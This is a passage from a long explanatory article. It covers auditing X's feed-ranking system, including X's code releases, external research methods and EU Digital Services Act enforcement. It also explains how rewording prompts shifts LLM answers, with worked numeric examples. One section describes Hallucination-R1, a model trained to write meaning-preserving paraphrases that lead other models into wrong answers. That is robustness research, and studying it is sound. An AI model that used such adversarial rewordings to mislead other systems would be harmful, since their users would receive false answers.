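Someone who knew every coefficient still could not work out whether post A or post B came first for a given person without the model's predictions. If the model put the chance of a reply to post B at 2.5% instead of 3%, the two posts would tie under the August coefficients, and at 2.4% post A would rank first. Rare reactions make the ranking even harder to reconstruct. On the raw arithmetic, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a report takes 0.234 off a score, which is more than post B's entire score. According to the guide, scaling inside the model also affects how much each term contributes in practice. But an observer could not estimate a chance that small by watching one person, who would have to see several thousand similar posts to report a handful of them.

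X's engineers can see Phoenix's predictions, but explaining why it predicted 3% is harder, just as explaining a chatbot's answer is hard. Phoenix is a transformer, with the same kinds of attention and feed-forward layers as language models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adapted it from its language model Grok-1.

A feed is easier to explain than a chatbot in one respect, because its last calculation is a sum of terms with plain names. X could tell a user that replies contributed 0.15 of post B's score of 0.175. The logit of "Austin" is also a sum, but its terms have no such names. Phoenix also computes each post's raw score independently of the other candidates.

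The greater difficulty for outsiders is that the input is hidden, so they cannot copy and share it as they could a question to a chatbot. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the version of Phoenix that X published in January 2026 based its predictions on the last 128 posts the user had engaged with. The August code also contains a learned representation of each user that persists between visits.

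Testing a feed also changes it. Someone who likes a post to see what happens adds to their own history, which affects their next feed. By contrast, a person can ask a chatbot the same question in ten wordings, in ten fresh conversations, without changing its weights. Over a longer period, earlier rankings can also affect later ones, because the ranking model learns from people's reactions to the posts they were shown and has no reactions to posts that stayed hidden. To offset this slightly, X can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers towards fifteenth or sixteenth place.

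Reactions are ambiguous, and the ranking gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's feed fills up with outrage because the system treats outrage as a sign of interest. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) relates the mismatch between the feed and people's values to tensions within engagement. People may reply to things they would rather not see.

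Platforms also keep changing their systems. X's cut to the reply coefficient, for example, would have made any earlier reconstruction wrong. Developers replace chatbots too, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can test the same one for years, while a feed has no such fixed copy. Facebook shifted its feed towards friends and family in 2016 and reduced the visibility of political and civic news in 2021. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) studied three interventions of this kind and reports an immediate and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds, although the number of political posts hardly changed. If a feed grows from 50 posts to 100 but still has ten political posts, their share falls from 20% to 10%. An outsider who measured only the share might think that the platform had removed political posts.

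A feed can look more stable than it is. X stores scored candidates for three minutes and can reuse them when the user refreshes, so a tester who reloads the page twice in that time may see results based on the same scores.

### What X has published since 2023

Secrecy is the one obstacle a platform could remove by itself, and X has removed much of it in stages. In March 2023 it published the structure of its system, in which a simple statistical model called the light ranker narrowed the pool of posts and a neural network called the heavy ranker made the predictions. However, NYU CSMaP found that the data were absent and that key parameters, the lists of input features and the trained weights were missing or only sketched. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) concluded that nobody could replicate the heavy ranker from what was available. Readers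 also disagreed about what the code meant. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* collects early reactions, one of which listed boosts of 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and 1 for a reply, almost the reverse of the heavy ranker's coefficients. The person who posted that reaction may have been looking at a different part of the pipeline.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, published an analysis of the 2023 release that made a more basic objection. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that data matter much more than code. Two models with different algorithms but the same training data will usually behave more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data, because the models learn the patterns in people's behaviour from the data. If so, a platform could publish all its code and still leave out most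 of the explanation for a ranking.

Social Media Today says that X never updated the 2023 code, despite Musk's promise, though Landian News describes at least one revision of the coefficients. On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to open a new version within seven days and update it every four weeks. The code appeared on 20 January. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X said in its documentation that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of its hand-written rules, leaving a Grok-based transformer that uses each user's history. Although the release made the system more public, removing those features made it harder to understand in some ways, since an engineer can at least explain a feature that another engineer wrote. In *Phoenix* (2026), xAI described the ranking model it released as example code.

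xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) records the next large update, on 15 May, which let outsiders run the retrieval and ranking models from end to end. The repository then had three commits, or saved sets of changes, where a four-week schedule would have produced five releases. A report for marketers by x4u cautions that the model files were demonstration or frozen versions, and that the live system's weights and experiments could differ.

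The release of 13 August 2026 went much further. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a Link Is Worth 40 Times a Like"), reports that it included the working coefficients and the code that filters posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the codebase had grown 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker themselves. X also began testing a page called Under the Hood, where some users can check whether X has labelled their account or posts in ways that could limit their reach.

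X still withholds the Grok systems that predict whether a post will break its rules. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company says publishing them would help spammers and other bad actors. This is a reasonable worry, but withholding the systems means a post can disappear for reasons no outsider can trace. The release also leaves out users' personal histories, which X could hardly publish. The coefficients can change at any time, so the published ones may be out of date.

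Outsiders also cannot confirm that the live feed runs the published code. X's older repository, *the algorithm*, refers to a separate internal repository with which the company meant to synchronise outside suggestions. Specialists in recommendation systems reviewed the new code before its release, but reading the code could not show them whether the running system matched it. Musk seems to have accepted this point. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that on 15 July he promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the running system matched it. No such check appears to have been published by the end of November 2026.

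### How researchers test feeds from outside

Researchers who can't inspect a feed's ranking system can still compare the posts it shows with a baseline, usually a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a person follows. X offers one called Following. The comparison can show which kinds of posts the ranking system favours, but not which step of the pipeline favoured them.

Scripted accounts are the cheapest method. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), researchers had AI agents operate accounts on X and browse both the For You and Following feeds. They measured how common political posts, toxic posts and other types were in For You relative to Following. If 30% of an account's For You posts were political and 20% of its Following posts were, the amplification would be 50%. The researchers averaged within each account before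 averaging across accounts, so that accounts active on more days did not count more. Because every account saw both feeds, differences between accounts could not explain the result. However, an account's behaviour in one feed may alter what it sees in the other, and scripted accounts lack the years of history that shape a real person's feed.

Data from volunteers address that last weakness. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets in the volunteers' engagement-ranked timelines with the first ten in chronological order. Musk's account gained the most from the ranking, 1,236, apparently a count of tweets. The next account gained 144. Reuters lost the most, 518, followed by the *New York Times* with 394.

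These numbers do not prove that the system was biased against news. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and news organisations post all day, so almost any other order would give them fewer places. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which used data from February 2023, also found about 4,800 accounts in participants' chronological feeds that they did not follow, compared with 7,400 that they did. These accounts appear because the data list a retweet under its original author, even when someone the participant follows passed it on.

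Randomised experiments can show what a feed does to people, since chance decides who gets which version. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes one that Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned active X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more and shifted towards more conservative political opinions. People who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other political side). The algorithmic feed contained more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer from traditional news organisations.

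One explanation for the asymmetry is that people who got the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed, which then included posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced. Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the study says the effects last after the algorithm is gone. The study is strong evidence that X's feed changed some opinions, but it does not show whether the candidate posts, the predictions or the coefficients caused the change. X has almost certainly replaced the ranking model since the participants used it.

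A seven-week period may also be unrepresentative. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions* simulated a switch to a chronological feed over many months and found that it increased engagement in about a third of those months. But the simulation counted users as followers of an account only if they had retweeted it in the previous month, which leaves out people who read without retweeting. Its results are weaker evidence than a real experiment's, but they are a good reason to repeat one at different times.

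*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) changed the ranking instead of switching it off. Researchers assigned consenting users to a control group or to one of five alternative rankers that altered the posts or comments they saw. Four rankers aimed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news. The researchers combined records of platform activity with several waves of surveys, and announced ten main outcomes in advance, including support for partisan violence, mental health and political knowledge. They report that it is possible to reduce polarisation without losing engagement. Announcing the outcomes in advance matters because researchers who chose them afterwards could report only the results that looked significant. Five rankers and ten outcomes make 50 comparisons with the control group, and at the usual 5% threshold two or three would look significant by chance alone.

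All of these experiments share a difficulty that *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) discusses. An ordinary randomised trial assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's result, but on a social network it does. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside researchers on a similar experiment, people with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and shared, so the experiment could not show what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. Other researchers, working without X's help, moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down in users' feeds. Moving only particular posts probably reduces the spillover between users, but the researchers had no access to X's algorithm and could only reorder what it had already chosen.

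### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to disclose some of the information these researchers lack. Under Article 27, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why some matter more than others. The article does not require code or coefficients, so X's August release goes well beyond it. Article 38 applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

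Article 40, which also applies to the largest services, lets regulators demand the data they need to check compliance and require a platform to explain how its recommender systems work. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections, though a platform may ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets. Under Article 40(12), researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that are already public on the platform. None of this would let an ordinary user reconstruct how their own feed was ranked.

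The right to leave a personalised feed may also achieve less than it seems to, because Gauthier and colleagues found no shift back in the opinions of people who left.

The Commission, the EU's executive, issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) lists the three violations: a misleading blue checkmark, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and restrictions on researchers' access to public data under Article 40(12). None concerns Article 27 or 38. The decision's one fact about ranking is that X gives more prominence to replies from paying subscribers, and still more to those on more expensive plans. Avaz's *EU kaznila X, kompaniju Ilona Maska sa 140 miliona dolara* reports that X had 90 days to submit a plan on advertising and researchers' access. The Commission approved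 X's action plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but approval does not mean that researchers have the data yet.

The Commission did not publish its decision against X, but a committee of the US House of Representatives did in January 2026. Alaphilippe (2026) writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that when his organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked for the document, it learned that the Commission feared publication would make companies less willing to cooperate. Outsiders can therefore see little of the evidence regulators collect about feeds, even when a case succeeds.

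More recent cases deal more directly with the ranking itself. In July 2026 the Commission found fault with personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook in a case about addictive design (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding against TikTok's For You feed (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The complaint is that the feed shows people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image more and more of them, and that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

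The Commission's findings on TikTok concern the same kind of choice as X's reply coefficient. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission found that TikTok prioritises viewing time over what users say they want, so pressing "not interested" does little to stop similar videos. The Commission suggested giving more weight to stated preferences and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. Socialmag's *TikTok : la Commission européenne accuse l'algorithme de violer le DSA* adds that TikTok offers the non-personalised feed the law requires, but that the Commission considers most users unable to find it. The Commission's own short notice does not mention this.

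TikTok rejects the findings and told Reuters that they misrepresent how its platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

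## How a change of wording reaches the answer

The two wordings of the Dallas question give a model different lists of tokens. "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is probably ten tokens long, and "Which city is the capital of the state that Dallas is in?" is probably thirteen. The differences pass through every layer before the model answers.

### From different tokens to a different first word

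The longer wording drops "containing", adds several short words and moves "Dallas" from ninth place to tenth. At the question mark, each attention head divides its attention among thirteen positions instead of ten. Suppose a head gives "Dallas" a score of 2 and every other position a score of 0. The share for "Dallas" is $e^2/(e^2+9)$, or 45%, in the shorter wording and $e^2/(e^2+12)$, or 38%, in the longer one. The head passes on less about Dallas, although the extra words add no information.

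Other heads shift in similar ways, the feed-forward network responds to the altered hidden state, and the next layer starts from inputs that already differ. These differences tend to grow from layer to layer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six open models the same texts or images with two different instructions, such as asking for the topic of a story and then for the emotion it expresses. A normalised squared distance between the hidden states was 0.0001 to 0.01 in the early layers and 0.1 to 1 in the top ones. Those instructions ask for different things, so the hidden states should end up far apart, and a rewording should usually separate them less.

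The last layer's hidden states for the two wordings produce two sets of logits, which may or may not rank the same token first. A different first token is often harmless, since both "Austin" and "The" can open a correct reply. But if one wording produces "Houston", the rest of the reply will probably treat Houston as the capital of Texas. When a model writes a chain of thought, the first difference may appear in the reasoning. The two chains can still reach the same answer, or one can contain a mistake that affects every step after it, including the answer.

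### How large a shift it takes

Whether the leading answer changes depends on its margin over the runner-up. If those two answers hold nearly all the probability, the leading one has the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin. Suppose a rewording lowers the margin by 0.6.

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 60% | 45% |
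| 1.0 | 0.4 | 73% | 60% |
| 4.0 | 3.4 | 98% | 97% |

The same shift reverses the answer in the first row and barely affects the one in the third. The answer in the second row stays the same, but another shift of the same size would reverse it. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that a rewording had little effect inside the model. A rewording can also make the leading answer more probable. If the margin rose from 0.4 to 1.0, the probability would go from 60% to 73%, and someone who saw only the most probable answer would not notice the change.

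A shift of 0.6 can come from many small changes, without any one part of the network going badly wrong. If thirty of the heads and feed-forward networks each changed their contribution to the margin by 0.1, up or down at random, the margin would typically move by about 0.55.

### Liu and Chu's bound

Two prompts with the same meaning would always get the same answer if the model mapped them to the same hidden state. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used calculus to study what happens when it doesn't. They treated the rest of the network, from some layer onwards, as a function that takes a hidden state $h$ and returns the log probability of a particular next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces this curved function with a straight-line approximation around the first prompt's hidden state:

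$$\log p(y\mid h_1)-\log p(y\mid h_0)\;\approx\; g\cdot(h_1-h_0)$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the hidden states for the two wordings. The gradient $g$ lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$\left|\,g\cdot(h_1-h_0)\,\right|\;\le\;\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert .$$

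If the hidden state has only two numbers, the gradient is $g=(0.3,\,-0.1)$, and the hidden states for the two wordings differ by $(1,\,2)$, the log probability changes by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The gradient and the difference have lengths of about 0.32 and 2.24, so the bound, which is their product, is about 0.71. The change would reach 0.71 only if the hidden state moved the same distance in the direction of the gradient.

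Liu and Chu tested whether the bound ever gets small enough to guarantee that the two log probabilities are close. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and ran them through eleven models, none with more than 4 billion weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, on a set of science questions, the distance between hidden states rose from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but not fast enough to compensate, so the bound rose, as it did in the other ten models.

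Researchers trained an image classifier to compare with language models and found that its middle layers brought pictures of the same class closer together. They concluded that language models lack this clustering and have to learn each wording separately, so nothing guarantees that two wordings get the same answer.

This explanation is plausible, but the bound supports it less than it seems to, because a high bound permits a large change without causing one. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions barely overlap, so a random difference would typically produce a change of only about 1.6% of the bound. The approximation is also reliable only when the two hidden states are close, and Liu and Chu accept that it may introduce errors. Their comparison with the image classifier also uses different measurements. They scaled the image vectors to length one before measuring distances, but describe the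 language-model distance as a plain subtraction, which can grow just because the hidden states get longer. The normalised distance that Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured also grew with depth, so longer hidden states are probably not the whole explanation.

Liu and Chu found more direct evidence by comparing the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of the share of template pairs in which one template leads to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. If 9 of 12 templates lead to the right answer, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree and the question scores 0.41. Within the same model family, models with a higher average bound had higher scores, though each family had only two or three models.

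They also overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's at a single layer and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the right answer normally differed by 2.49 between wordings, a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting a quarter of the way through the network cut the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2.

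The improvement with depth is partly built into the test. The logits depend only on the final hidden state at the last position, so overwriting that state would remove the difference completely, whatever had caused it. It is more informative that a third of the difference disappeared when the researchers changed the hidden state only a quarter of the way through the layers.

### Why templates move logits more than questions do

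Liu and Chu paired every template with every question, so they could estimate how much of the variation in the next token's logit came from each. Templates accounted for more of the variation than questions did in nine of the eleven models, all except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

Some prompt templates for multiple-choice questions end with "Answer:", some tell the model to reply with A, B, C or D, and others stop after the last option. A model that has just processed "Answer:" gives option letters high logits. Without that cue, it might give more probability to a word such as "The". The template can thus change the logits of all four letters without changing which letter has the highest logit.

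Suppose one template gives A and B logits of 5 and 3, and another gives them 9 and 7. Both logits rise by 4, but the margin is still 2 and the answer is still A. Liu and Chu also found that the log probabilities of right and wrong options changed by similar amounts between wordings. This would be expected if templates often moved all the letters together, although similar sizes alone don't prove that the changes were in the same direction. Their result is good evidence that templates affect logits, and weaker evidence that templates affect answers more than questions do.

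Cheng and Kriegeskorte's work suggests why a template might have a similar effect on many questions. They looked for a single mathematical transformation that would turn the hidden states under the first instruction into those under the second for every text. Adding the same list of numbers to each hidden state explained the largest share of the change. More complicated transformations helped, especially in later layers, and brought the model's behaviour closer to what the second instruction produced. The transformations stayed largely the same when the researchers reworded the second instruction.

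Liu and Chu found that, among small edits to a prompt, typing errors usually changed hidden states the most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A typing error can split one familiar token into several unfamiliar pieces, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Reordering many tokens also had more effect than reordering a few. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether reordering has more effect than replacing a word.

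### Order, labels and competing answers

Prompts often include worked examples, and their order can affect the answer even though it carries no information about the task. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that changing the examples, their order or the prompt format could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text.

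These preferences change an answer only when they are larger than the model's margin between the options. For example, a prompt for classifying reviews might end with a positive example that adds 0.85 to the logit of "positive" for every review. A review that would otherwise be negative by 0.5 then comes out positive by 0.35, while one that would be negative by 3 stays negative. Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". If the model then gave "positive" 70% and "negative" 30%, the difference in logits would be ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and they could correct for it.

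Option letters cause a similar problem in multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the logit of A, regardless of the option beside it. If the correct answer is at A and swaps places with its main rival at B, the correct answer loses 0.3 and the rival gains 0.3. The margin falls by 0.6, enough to reverse the first answer in the table above. In 2026, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier tested newer models on questions from the World Values Survey and found that the order of the options affected all of them, though larger models were generally more stable.

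When a model writes out its answer instead of choosing a letter, different phrasings of the same answer split its probability, an effect that Holtzman and colleagues named in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Suppose a model gives "nurse" 36%, "doctor" 32% and "physician" 26%. "Doctor" and "physician" mean the same thing here and total 58%, but the most probable single word is "nurse". If rewording the question shifts 8 points from "physician" to "doctor", the answer becomes "doctor" at 40%, although the total for that meaning is still 58%.

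In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, the question is what someone should use to submerge himself in water. One of the listed answers is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub", which isn't on the list, takes some of its probability. They proposed scoring each answer by how much the question raises its probability compared with a general prompt for the same kind of task:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid \text{question})}{p(y\mid \text{general prompt})}$$

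Scoring each answer by how much the question raises its probability stops the model from choosing an answer just because it is a common phrase. This method improved GPT-2's and GPT-3's scores on a range of multiple-choice tests. Having the model answer with a letter avoids splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer, but brings back the model's preferences for particular letters.

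### Changing the format

Changing only the punctuation in a question can change a model's answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. With spaces between the words, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Commas corrected the answers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B but did not change Llama-3.2-1B's. When the list held ten different words, Llama-3.2-1B counted them correctly with spaces but answered 14 with commas.

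Venkatesh trained a simple linear formula to predict the right count from the model's hidden states. In Llama-3.2-1B, the formula was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer onwards, even when the model answered incorrectly. The leading number entering layer 14 was 12, and the layer's feed-forward network changed it to 8. Switching off late blocks like this one changed the wrong output, so they help to cause the error.

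It is less clear that the model had already counted correctly. The test prompts differed only in word count, so the formula could have relied on prompt length. Venkatesh's result does show that the model contained enough information to recover the count, and that a late layer favoured a different number.

Language models also grade other models' work, and their grades can depend on the requested answer format. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because a model could require a 4 before answering "Yes", but a reader could draw different conclusions from them about the same pair.

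To find where the formats diverge, Feldhus and colleagues built pairs of prompts of equal length that deserved opposite judgements. For prompts that asked for a rating and prompts that asked for a category, such as yes or no, they traced the connections that caused the difference in the model's expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between the two judgements.

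The rating and category circuits shared some parts in the middle and late layers, but each also had its own parts nearer the output. For example, Feldhus and colleagues analysed 17 attention heads on a grammar task in Gemma-3-12B and found that 3 belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the category circuit. They think the shared parts make the judgement and the separate parts convert it into the requested answer.

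To test this idea, researchers copied the activations of the shared parts from a prompt that earned a top rating into a yes/no prompt that would normally get "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive label in at least 99% of pairs on four of the five tasks. The same change usually failed in most other models. Of the 24 combinations with results, 16 had success rates below 50%, and several were close to zero.

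Feldhus and colleagues think the later, format-specific parts blocked the transferred judgement in those cases, but they acknowledge that the supposedly shared activations may themselves have been specific to the format. Pushing the activations along a single direction still changed the output in cases where copying the whole pattern did not, which supports their explanation. The two-stage account fits Qwen2.5-7B very well, but it is not yet a general explanation of inconsistent ratings.

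### Where two wordings come apart

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to paraphrase factual questions so that other models would answer them wrongly. They kept only paraphrases that a language model judged to have the same meaning as the original. The paraphrases that caused mistakes and those that didn't had very similar distributions of length and grammatical depth, so longer or more complicated sentences did not explain the errors.

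For a few questions, Yu and colleagues also looked at how the preference for an answer developed across the network's layers. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the final table of weights to the hidden state after each layer, as if the network had stopped there. They then compared the log probabilities of the first tokens of the right and wrong answers. The correct answer to one question was "Greek", but one paraphrase led to "film" and another to "English". The original and reworded questions gave similar results through the early and middle layers. In the later layers, the original moved towards "Greek" and the paraphrases towards the wrong answers.

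These are selected examples, and Yu and colleagues describe them as diagnostic evidence rather than proof of a cause. The logit lens can also miss early differences, because the first layers have not yet put their information into the form that the final table uses. Liu and Chu found that hidden states drift apart throughout the network, which is compatible with a preference for the wrong answer becoming visible only near the end.

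Another measurement by Yu and colleagues is less convincing. The combined representation of question and answer moved further when a paraphrase caused an error than when it didn't. But the answer had changed whenever there was an error, so a larger movement was almost guaranteed.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, intervened in the computation of four open models. They asked the models to rate their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7, then changed the grammar of the statements. For example, they rewrote a statement that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate as a passive sentence, as a sentence beginning "It is the vaccination certificate that", and with "make a request for" in place of "request". They also included negated statements and opposites, which should change a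 model's rating.

The researchers saved the activations from the original statement and substituted them, one layer at a time, while the model processed the rewritten one. Replacing a whole layer's output at the last position brought the ratings closest to the original, especially in the middle and late layers. Replacing only the output of the attention heads or the feed-forward network had much less effect. As with Liu and Chu's test, success in the late layers is partly guaranteed, because a late hidden state already contains most of what determines the answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the places where a substitution can restore the rating need not be where the difference began.

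The evidence on meaning-preserving edits also comes mainly from the two smaller models. The larger Gemma and Qwen models changed their answers too rarely after such edits, so the researchers analysed only negations and opposites for them. The pattern was similar for edits that preserved the meaning and edits that changed it, which suggests that late layers carry a change of answer forward in much the same way whatever caused it.

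### Telling wording apart from chance

If a chatbot picks at random between two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time. Getting different answers after asking each wording once is therefore weak evidence that the rewording had an effect.

Experimenters can avoid random variation from sampling by always taking the most probable token, as Yu and colleagues did for the models that answered their questions. Alternatively, they can ask each version many times, as Huang and colleagues did when they drew 30 ratings for every statement at a temperature of 0.8. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a margin of 0.4 between two answers becomes 0.5, and the leading answer's probability rises from 60% to 62%. Huang and colleagues separated three sources of variation: the subject of the statement, its wording, and random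 sampling.

When Gemma-3-4B rated sentences beginning "It is ... that" on a seven-point scale, sampling typically made two ratings differ by 0.42 points. Changing the wording made them differ by 1.23 points, and changing the subject by 2.14. Wording clearly mattered here, though part of the effect may come from meaning, since "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" can suggest that they should not request anything else. In Qwen3-14B, replacing verbs such as "request" with "make a request for" moved ratings by only about 0.28 points, no more than sampling did.

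A commercial service can give different replies to the same prompt even if it always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real systems keep more digits, but a model performs billions of operations for every token, so rounding can still affect which token is most probable.

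In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which traced much of the variation in replies to the same prompt to the way servers process several users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is, and a change in that number can change the order of the arithmetic. The company asked Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most probable token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were the same.

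Rounding usually changes logits by tiny amounts, so it can reverse a choice only when two tokens are almost tied. A rewording that moves the margin by 0.6 can reverse many more choices. But in a long reply, rounding has many chances to change a token. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, about 63% of 1,000-token replies would contain at least one change, and everything after it could differ as well. Researchers who test a commercial chatbot can't control which requests share its server, so they need to repeat each exact wording and measure how often its answers differ before they compare it with another wording.

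## How often rewording changes answers, and what reduces it

Models vary widely in how often their answers change even when the prompt is not reworded. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, gave nine models 285 short dilemmas, such as whether to first lead a dog out of shallow water or rescue an e-book reader that has fallen in. They ran every prompt four times in fresh conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, never switched between the two choices on 92% of the prompts, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

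The noise floor is how often answers disagree across repeated runs of the identical prompt. Only disagreement above that level is evidence that wording affects the answers. The floor is probably lower for plain factual questions than for dilemmas, where the model's probabilities for the two options are likely to be close.

### Meaning and scoring

A sound test also needs rewordings that keep the meaning. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model replace words with synonyms. One question asked which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so a psychology student might also hesitate over the new version. A model that gets it wrong may do so only because the theory's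 name is missing.

The scoring has to accept any correct phrasing, because rewording a question often changes the style of the reply, and a rigid scoring rule can count that as a change of answer. If the scoring program accepts only the exact reply "Austin", and the model replies "Austin" to one wording of the Dallas question and "It's Austin, Texas" to another, the program will mark the first right and the second wrong, although the model gave the same answer both times.

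### Measures of accuracy and stability

Suppose a researcher asks a model four questions in five wordings each, including the original wording, and gets these results.

| Question | Answer to the original wording | Right answers out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 5 |
| 2 | Right | 4 |
| 3 | Wrong | 1 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 |

Original accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in their original wording, and most published test scores are of this kind. Here it is two out of four, or 50%. Average accuracy is the share of right answers over all the wordings, which is 10 out of 20, also 50%. Best-case accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in at least one wording, which is 75%. Strict accuracy is the share it gets right in every wording, which is 25%.

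Best-case and strict accuracy depend on how many wordings the researcher tries. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each wording right, its strict accuracy will be about 59% with five wordings and 35% with ten. Best-case accuracy rises as the number of wordings grows, so both measures are comparable only between tests that use a similar number of wordings.

Two further measures compare the answer to the original wording with the most common result across all wordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which they differ. The flip rate is the share of originally right answers for which the most common result is not right, and a similar rate covers originally wrong answers that become right. The mismatch and flip rates are both zero in the table because the original result matches the most common one on all four questions.

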